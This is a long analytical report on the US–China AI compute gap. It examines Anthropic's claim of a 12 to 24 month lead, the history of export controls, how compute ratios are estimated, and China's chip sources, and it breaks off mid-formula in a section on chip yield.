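# Compute ("hashrate") advantage in US–China AI competition and the case for a lasting 12 to 24 month lead

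## The claim of a 12 to 24 month lead and the words it uses

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* is a policy paper about competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published it on 14 May 2026. The paper's central claim is that the US and its allies have much more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) than China, and that if they protect this advantage now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of a given date. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers its proposals would hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion as well as a political one.

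### Two scenarios and three requests

Both scenarios are set in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the first, the US has tightened its chip controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, Chinese AI firms find customers only in a small group of autocracies, and the US has leverage over China on trade and AI governance. The lead also attracts allies and talent, which help extend it.

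In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps in its controls open or widened them. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China makes up for that by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure abroad, and data centres from Huawei and Alibaba are common in poorer countries. China can spare the chips for those data centres because American chips help to meet demand at home.

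In its introduction, Anthropic warns of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in this second scenario they still trail by a few months. Anthropic puts today's American lead at "at least several months", so the choice is between a lead of about the present size and a much longer one.

About two weeks later, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the pairing as a false dichotomy in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has some justification, because the scenarios change the policy and the outcome together. They leave out a world in which the US tightens its controls and China still stays close, and one in which the US relaxes them and its lead still grows. Judging what the controls achieve requires some idea of how likely those two worlds are.

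Ding also objects to the deadline. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the date is 2028. Ding may overstate the slip, since AI that arrives in 2027 would still be there in 2028. But he has a good reason to care about the date, because controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that drawback matters more the longer AI takes to affect national power.

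Anthropic asks policymakers for three things:

- Close the gaps in the chip controls, which include smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in data centres abroad, and the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
- Deter unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model against that company's rules.
- Promote the export of American AI hardware and models.

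Anthropic had emphasized chips before. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate as the company's head of national security policy, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

### Where the figure comes from

The figure of 12 to 24 months appears twice in the paper, once as a possibility and once as a fact in the first scenario. Anthropic gives no calculation or source for it.

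The closest thing to a basis for the claim came two months later. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Tarun Chhabra, speaking at the Aspen Security Forum in July, put the current lead at six to nine months, as "kind of an average if you look at models". He said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. By those numbers, the lead without distillation would be twice as long and fall in the lower half of Anthropic's range, with no change in the supply of chips. This is an executive's estimate with no published method, and it assumes that Chinese firms never distilled at all, not that they stop after years of learning from the practice.

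The top of the 12 to 24 month range would require a much sharper slowdown in Chinese progress than the bottom. Suppose that a lead of nine months means that Chinese models can do today what American models could do nine months ago. That lead would grow to 12 months between mid-2026 and mid-2028 if Chinese developers slowed mildly, making 21 months' worth of American progress in 24 months, or seven-eighths of the American pace. A lead of six months would grow to 24 over the same period only if they came close to stalling, making six months' worth of progress, or a quarter of the American pace.

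### The argument as five premises

Anthropic does not number its steps, but the argument needs all of these:

1. The US and its allies have far more compute than China and can keep it so.
2. More compute yields better models sooner.
3. China stays close through access to American chips and American models, and policy can close both channels.
4. With those channels closed, the lead would grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028.
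5. A lead of that length brings lasting economic and strategic advantage.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of being right, so it matters which premises are well supported.

In the second premise, Anthropic argues that compute lets developers run experiments, that experiments lead to better algorithms, and that better models then help to build their successors. Anthropic uses this loop to answer the objection that a chip shortage will push Chinese developers to invent ways around it. On this view, better algorithms increase what developers can do with their compute but cannot replace it. The loop would also make the lead last, since without it the US would have to win its advantage in chips again with each generation.

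On the third premise, there is good evidence that Chinese developers have depended on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. But Chinese firms could buy much of that hardware legally, so the finding does not show how much of today's supply a crackdown on smuggling and foreign data centres would remove. A lack of money may also limit Chinese developers. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage of Chinese labs, especially startups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Anthropic agrees that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to keep up. Stricter controls would change less to the extent that these labs could not afford more chips anyway.

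The main reason to doubt the fifth premise comes from Anthropic itself. It describes four fronts of competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks capability first, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit there by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) takes a position close to this. It grants that the US would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute", but argues that China is mostly competing on efficiency and on putting AI to use. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* further objects that two countries whose capabilities differ by only months are in a dead heat. Whether 24 months would still be a dead heat depends on how fast the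 technology is moving and what the leader can do in that time.

### Chips, training and FLOP

The AI models at issue each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of these at once. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that compute, "the processing power used to train and run AI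 models", was the most important input to winning.

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and training runs in total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and in practice a large training run might get 40% of that out of it. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 such chips would then take about 96 days:

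10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

With 3,000 chips, the same run would take more than two and a half years. No developer would wait that long. It would train a smaller model or look for a more efficient method, so a chip shortage can't be converted directly into a number of months of delay. Inference uses the same chips, so a developer that is short of them must also choose between serving customers and training its next model.

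### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

An export control bars companies from selling certain goods abroad without a government licence. In October 2022, the US introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China, which also covered chipmaking equipment. The controls defined restricted chips partly by processing performance and partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. Interconnect speed matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips.

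Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon had a product that fell just outside the definition. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, explained in testimony to Congress that the company blew fuses on its A100 chips, which permanently slowed the interconnect but left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. It also sold the H800 there. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood by December 2022 that these sales would defeat its purpose, but it did not change the thresholds until October 2023. By then, Chinese buyers had acquired enormous numbers of both chips.

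In December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The following month the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), the release caused a reassessment of where the competition stood.

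The US government then began to loosen its policy. By August 2025, it had approved limited sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls. IFP also reported that President Trump was talking about letting China have a weakened version of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, with "30% to 50%" taken off. In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. When Anthropic wrote five months later, it was arguing against the direction of recent policy, though Congress was working on bills to tighten the rules again.

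### The word "hashrate"

Compute is sometimes called "hashrate", which strictly means the number of guesses a machine makes per second when mining Bitcoin. Computers on the Bitcoin network compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger. Each computer runs inputs through a hash function, a formula that scrambles data into an unpredictable number, and wins if it finds a result below a set target. The only way to find one is to guess. Ylonen's *"hashrate" meaning in English* (2025), a dictionary entry based on Wiktionary, notes that the word can also mean the estimated total for the whole network. ViaBTC's *What Is Hashrate?*, a mining company's guide, explains that miners do not all report their rates to a central system, so tracking services estimate the total from how quickly the network has recently added batches of transactions and how hard the guessing currently is. Hashes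 cannot be converted into FLOP, and modern Bitcoin machines cannot train a model because their chips compute only one fixed formula.

The US and China have competed for hashrate in the literal sense, Bitcoin mining power, but that contest has no bearing on AI. Miller reported in *U.S. Takes Bitcoin Mining Crown; Stronghold’s IPO Pricing* (2021) that the US had overtaken China as the largest Bitcoin miner, with 35.4% of global hashrate.

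The word probably reached AI writing through translation. The Chinese term *suanli* (算力), literally "calculating power", can mean either mining power or computing power in general. The Wiktionary-based entry lists it as a Mandarin word for hashrate, and the entry *算力* in Mandarin Banana, a dictionary for learners, gives only "hash rate (digital currency mining)". A translator or program that relied on such an entry would turn a Chinese sentence about AI compute into an English one about AI hashrate. According to a usage note in another online dictionary's unsigned entry for *算力*, the word became common through cryptocurrency mining in the 2010s and then again through AI. This is consistent with the translation explanation but is weak evidence for it, and none of these entries documents an actual mistranslation. English speakers may also have brought the word from Bitcoin mining to AI themselves,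 since miners have been moving into AI. Eleven listed mining companies have committed roughly 2,700 megawatts of power to it, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain assets agents and blind spots* (2026).

Anthropic uses "compute" throughout its paper, never "hashrate". Chinese officials use *suanli* in the same broad sense, and English translators usually render it as "computing power", as in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* from MIIT, China's industry ministry, which sets targets for 2023 to 2025. CAICT, a state think tank, had earlier estimated the whole country's *suanli* at 135 exaflops, or 135 × 10^18 FLOP per second, in its *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021). That total includes general-purpose servers but not personal computers or phones.

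## How a country's AI computing power is counted

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so every figure for American or Chinese compute is an estimate, and it depends heavily on what its author decided to count. The basic sum is the same each time. For each type of chip, the estimator multiplies the number of chips that belong to the country on a given date by that chip's speed relative to a reference chip, then adds up the results:

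C = n₁ × (s₁ ÷ s₀) + n₂ × (s₂ ÷ s₀) + …

Here n is the number of chips of each type, s is their rated speed and s₀ is the speed of the reference chip. C is measured in H100-equivalents if the reference chip is Nvidia's H100, or in B300-equivalents if it is the newer B300, which is about two and a half times as fast. The compute ratio is the American C divided by the Chinese C.

The formula does not settle which chips belong to a country, or which kind of speed matters. Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan of IFP, which favours strict chip controls, show how much hangs on this in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026). They project the ratio for the end of 2026 in several ways:

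| What is counted | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
| --- | --- |
| Chips located in the country | about 11 |
| Chips used by firms based in the country | 8.1 |
| Average of the top five developers | 10 (80% interval: 6 to 18) |
| Memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed | 6.2 |

Writers can therefore correctly cite the same report for a ratio of 11 or 6.2, depending on whether they want the American advantage to look large or small. The interval in the third row is also wide. Even under a single counting rule, Pilz and Khan give a one-in-five chance that the true ratio is below 6 or above 18.

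### Location, ownership and use

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents a large cluster of chips from the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Those chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by the user's home country.

Aqib Zakaria tried to add up everything that Chinese developers can use in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He arrived at these medians, in H100-equivalents:

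- 460,000 in foreign chips that Chinese firms bought legally
- 452,000 in smuggled chips
- 904,000 in Chinese-made chips
- 1,026,000 in chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the chips abroad, it falls to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from a press report, is lower still at 1.16 million. That figure excludes both smuggled chips and computing abroad.

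The choice of rule affects the ratio more through China's total than through America's because China's is much smaller. If the American total stays fixed and Chinese firms use 36% as much compute abroad as there is inside China, the ratio drops from 11 to 8.1. Zakaria's medians put that figure at 56%. But a count by user also adds the chips American firms use abroad to the American total, so his estimate and the projection by Pilz and Khan may be close.

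Zakaria considers remote access the most uncertain part of his total, but his estimate of smuggled chips could also be far from the true number. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those were all H100s, they would equal about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice Zakaria's estimate for smuggled chips, and the number would be higher if some were newer models. Some of the chips may have arrived after Zakaria did his count.

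A count by user still doesn't show which country's models benefit from the chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. When an American firm runs a Chinese open-weight model in an American data centre, all three rules count the chips as American.

### From electricity to chips

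Chip ownership is a nearly useless measure of a single developer's computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses. OpenAI's use is the easiest to estimate because it is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

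To convert that power into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chip types matched Nvidia's sales mix as OpenAI expanded. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the electricity that each type needs in a data centre: about 1,450 watts for an H100, and about 2,090 watts for a GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Dividing the power among the types gives a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. This gave a similar result, 1.64 million, so the estimate looks fairly solid.

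Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million, is less reliable because it is based mainly on a rival's estimate. In a memo, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

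Pilz and Khan project that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, or roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents. They project 350,000 B300-equivalents for Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, and 35,000 for DeepSeek. OpenAI would then have about five times as much compute as Seed and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek. The Chinese figures must rest on less direct evidence, since no Chinese developer has published its capacity over time as OpenAI has.

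### Stock, additions and dates

The ratios above compare stocks, meaning all the chips in place on a given date. Comparing the chips added over a year can give very different results. IFP put the ratio of yearly additions at 31 to 1 if China received no American chips, legally or through smuggling, and at less than 4 to 1 if the US sold China the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip. Stocks change less abruptly because they include chips acquired in earlier years.

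The ratio of American to Chinese computing power can change within a few years because the stock grows so quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips added during a year make up about 70% of the computing power in place at the end of it. If one country added far more than the other for a few years, the ratio of their stocks would therefore move most of the way to the ratio of their additions. The two countries' figures also need to be from the same date, because comparing an American figure for December with a Chinese figure for the previous June would inflate the ratio by a factor of about 1.8 through growth alone.

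The US lead looks largest when measured by production. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP estimates that the US will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. This ratio helps show how well China can supply itself, but it is a poor measure of the computing power available to Chinese developers because it excludes chips from other Chinese chipmakers and from abroad.

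Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

### Arithmetic speed and memory

Estimators usually rate chips by arithmetic speed, but each chip has more than one speed because it works faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit numbers. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about double its rating for the more precise 16-bit numbers.

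Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes per second, so if a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip can read them all about 47 times per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H100 can do enough arithmetic for thousands of tokens per second. With only one user, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Developers reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user, but the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation.

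The US-to-China ratio falls when Pilz and Khan count by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read from memory. This is because Chinese developers' chips tend to lag further behind US chips in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's table of chip specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C has 30% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 but 40% of its memory bandwidth.

Zakaria estimates that Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these chips add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to his total, but he thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users (inference). If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, they would add 1.5 million, and China's inference capacity would look much larger than it does in his total.

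Counting only arithmetic speed also misses differences between American chips, such as the H100 and H200, which it treats as equal. IFP notes that the two contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, but that the H200 has more and better memory and runs models faster.

Arithmetic speed is the better guide to training, but memory bandwidth is often the better guide to inference. The 6.2 to 1 ratio is therefore probably more useful for comparing how much AI each country can use than for judging which can train the larger model.

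### Rated speed and actual use

All these figures use the speeds that manufacturers advertise. A Huawei Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's advertised 16-bit speed, but Epoch AI reports that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. Zakaria counts China's 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as 499,000 H100-equivalents. At DeepSeek's rate, they would equal about 390,000. The gap may be larger in big clusters, where Huawei's chips have a history of poor efficiency and its software has a reputation for crashing.

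Chips also stand idle, so any estimate of their number based on the work they do depends on how much they are used. Nick Corvino made such an estimate for ChinaTalk as a check on Zakaria. He estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China would need 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, which made about 558,000, and then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment. Dividing by 20% gave 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

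The match is only limited support for the estimate. Corvino points out that the answer is 5.6 million if 10% of the chips are working and 1.9 million if 30% are. The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. By his numbers, the work needs only about 270,000 H100-equivalents running on average. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million, half of what he and Zakaria found.

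### China's official totals

China publishes totals for its computing power in exaflops. The newest is 1,590 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A reader quoted this figure, in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration.

Comparing this total with the American estimates requires knowing the numerical precision of the operations it counts. If they are 8-bit operations, the total equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. If they are 16-bit, it equals 1.6 million, which would be close to Zakaria's count of the chips inside China. If they are 32-bit, the number would be far higher.

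Even if the precision were settled, China's official total wouldn't measure the same thing as the estimates of American computing power. The official total presumably covers data centres on Chinese soil, so it would miss the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and it is unclear whether it includes smuggled chips, which their owners have reason to hide. Outside researchers estimate the American total from sales, spending and electricity use. Dividing one of their estimates by China's 1,590 EFLOPS would therefore compare two totals that were counted under different rules.

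The official series is also an unreliable guide to China's growth. The new figure is almost 12 times CAICT's 2021 total, but the 2021 total also included general-purpose servers. The two figures would need to use the same precision and definition to show how fast China's AI computing has grown.

### Whether AI chips work like Bitcoin machines

If AI compute behaved like Bitcoin's hashrate, a single national ratio would be enough. Hashes are interchangeable, so it makes no difference whether a country's mining machines are in one building or spread across a thousand. A miner's income also depends only on its share of the total. A miner with 10% of the world's hashrate can expect 10% of the new coins. If every miner doubles its machines, none earns more, because the network makes mining harder to keep the supply of new coins steady.

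AI chips are partly interchangeable. They are fairly close to fully interchangeable for inference, because different data centres can answer different users' questions and chips of different types can share the load. Parrack (2026) relies on this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* when he argues that a 9 to 1 advantage in compute would let the US deploy roughly nine times as many AI workers as China, even if Chinese models were just as good. His argument doesn't depend on how many companies own the chips.

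Training is different because the chips must constantly exchange results. Ten clusters of 3,000 chips have the same total speed as one cluster of 30,000, but without very fast links between them they can't finish a training run as quickly. Training also needs better chips, and Corvino thinks China may have plenty of compute for inference but still be short of the H800s and smuggled Blackwells it needs to train new frontier models.

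Distance from the developer matters less, because the fast links that training needs are inside the data centre. An engineer in Beijing can start a training run in Johor, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference. Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use foreign data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader objected that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle, and this seems right.

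The other half of the hashrate comparison, that rewards depend on each side's share of total compute, doesn't hold for training. A run of 10^26 FLOP produces the same model whether the developer's rival has twice as many chips or 50 times as many. If both countries triple their compute, the ratio stays the same, but both can train much better models. Pilz and Khan's figure for Seed is a fifth of OpenAI's, but it is still nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the smaller side has enough compute for a particular purpose, so a reader also needs the absolute amount.

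Shares of computing power have some effect on sales, because customers compare the models on offer and a developer with few chips may have to turn customers away or charge more. But cheaper and better AI attracts more use, so developers are not dividing a fixed total the way Bitcoin miners divide a fixed supply of coins.

### When the smaller country pools its chips

Because training depends on how much compute one developer can bring together, a country with less compute could in principle catch up by concentrating it. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, works through this possibility. It estimates that in 2024 the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, or five times as many in the US, and expects these shares to hold through 2027. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, while American compute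 stays spread across projects, the largest of which has 15 to 20%. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

The group took this as grounds for confidence, since the US stays ahead even though China pools two-thirds of its chips and America pools hardly any. Later estimates are less favorable to the US. If China pooled two-thirds of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 1.9 million in one pool, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project had assumed that the leading American developer would be larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10 to 15% of the world's operational compute and that the five largest American developers together have less than half.

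Still, more than a third of Zakaria's total consists of chips abroad, which a Chinese national project would have trouble taking over and which the US could try to cut off. Two-thirds of the chips inside China would amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic had at the time. They would be a mix of Huawei chips, H20s and smuggled Nvidia chips in many places, and the firms that gave them up could no longer use them to serve customers. Theoretical totals can also greatly overstate what a country can train. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips could together perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough on paper for a hundred runs of 10^26. It still judged them insufficient to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared them, many of the chips were being used for inference, and large clusters of them ran inefficiently.

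The 2026 figures also give little sign that China's compute is more concentrated than America's. Pilz and Khan estimate the US–China ratio at 10 to 1 for the top five developers and 8.1 to 1 for all users, which would mean that the leading American developers hold a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese developers do of theirs. This finding is weak because the interval is wide, and it depends on which developers one compares. Parrack puts the ratio between one leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1, much lower than his national figure of 9 to 1.

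The US could pool its chips as well, though its developers are private competitors and would probably resist. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice Zakaria's total for China. A Chinese national project could therefore match one American company for a time, but only by taking compute away from most other uses of AI in China. It would lose its advantage if the American companies pooled their chips too.

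## Where China's computing power comes from and how the gap may change

Chinese developers get AI computing power in five ways: they buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in data centres abroad, use Chinese-designed chips that foreign factories made for front companies, and use chips made in China. Each source has different limits, so a forecast of the US–China compute ratio depends on which sources grow.

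Erich Grunewald, who had earlier co-written an estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast how much China would acquire in 2026. His central figure was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. By arithmetic speed, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected it to consist of:

- Nvidia H200s that Chinese firms import legally: about 60%, or 190,000 B300-equivalents
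- Huawei's Ascend chips made in China: about 25%, or 80,000
- smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies: the remaining 15%, or about 50,000

He left out rented chips because the Chinese firms don't own them.

### Legal imports

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so Grunewald's forecast implied that about 480,000 H200s would reach China in 2026. Far fewer did. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in February that Nvidia had made no sales in the two months since President Trump allowed them. In July, a US commerce official still spoke of a "very small quantity", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in August that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion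 in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

Licensed sales to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Nvidia stopped shipping and has no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If an H200 costs $25,000, the two quarters' sales come to at most 130,000 chips, about a quarter of what Grunewald expected.

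The Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the government had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company must keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

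The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the roughly $3.3 billion in sales covered 600,000 chips, the price would have been about $5,500 each, which is far too low. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales to China yet, or the reported number may be too high. If the chips are in Hong Kong, Beijing could let them in and increase the computing power inside China by about a third, based on Zakaria's count.

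### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations. They total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.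 In its central case, it assumes that a quarter of smuggling is detected, so if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 600,000. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each of which might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets a median of 700,000 chips.

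The two results are close, but both methods rely on uncertain estimates. The detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the range of sales per seller is wide enough to fit almost any total. The evidence that smuggling is large is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure, because the true total could be as low as the publicly alleged one only if the detection rate were very high.

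Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because he assumed the chips were older models. The two estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more powerful.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Grunewald's forecast for 2026 included only about 120,000 from smuggling and proxies combined. That could be right if the authorities have broken up the main smuggling networks, as recent cases suggest. A large supply of legal H200s would also have reduced demand for smuggled chips, but that supply did not arrive.

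### Rented chips abroad

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips Chinese firms rent. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million that chipmakers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and chips that American frontier developers use. That leaves about 9 million, and Chinese firms would have to rent all of these to reach the upper bound. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, which comes from press reports of particular deals.

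It has probably grown since. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that the largest cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents, or about 625,000 H100-equivalents, in the summer of 2026. That one cluster would nearly equal King's lower bound and would have several times the computing power of all the H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China this year.

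On 16 November the US issued rules against using advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At $40,000 per B300, the lower figure would buy 1.1 million chips, more than three times Grunewald's forecast for everything China would acquire in 2026. Some of that money would have gone on networking equipment, and some of the data centres serve other customers too. Even so, renting chips abroad looks like the source of Chinese computing power with the most room to grow, and the one Washington can do most to cut off.

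### Chips made abroad through proxies

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make many of their parts. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of silicon wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, through a front company, Sophgo. The SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million logic dies this way. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so they were enough for up to 1.45 million chips.

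Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by about mid-2026. They believe TSMC also makes processors and network switches for Huawei's data centres through shell companies. Those parts don't count as AI chips, but they free up Chinese factories to make more Ascends.

### What limits Chinese factories

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older ones and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one in transistor density through 2030.

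Yield, the share of dies that work, is the next problem. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model is

Y = e^(−D × A)

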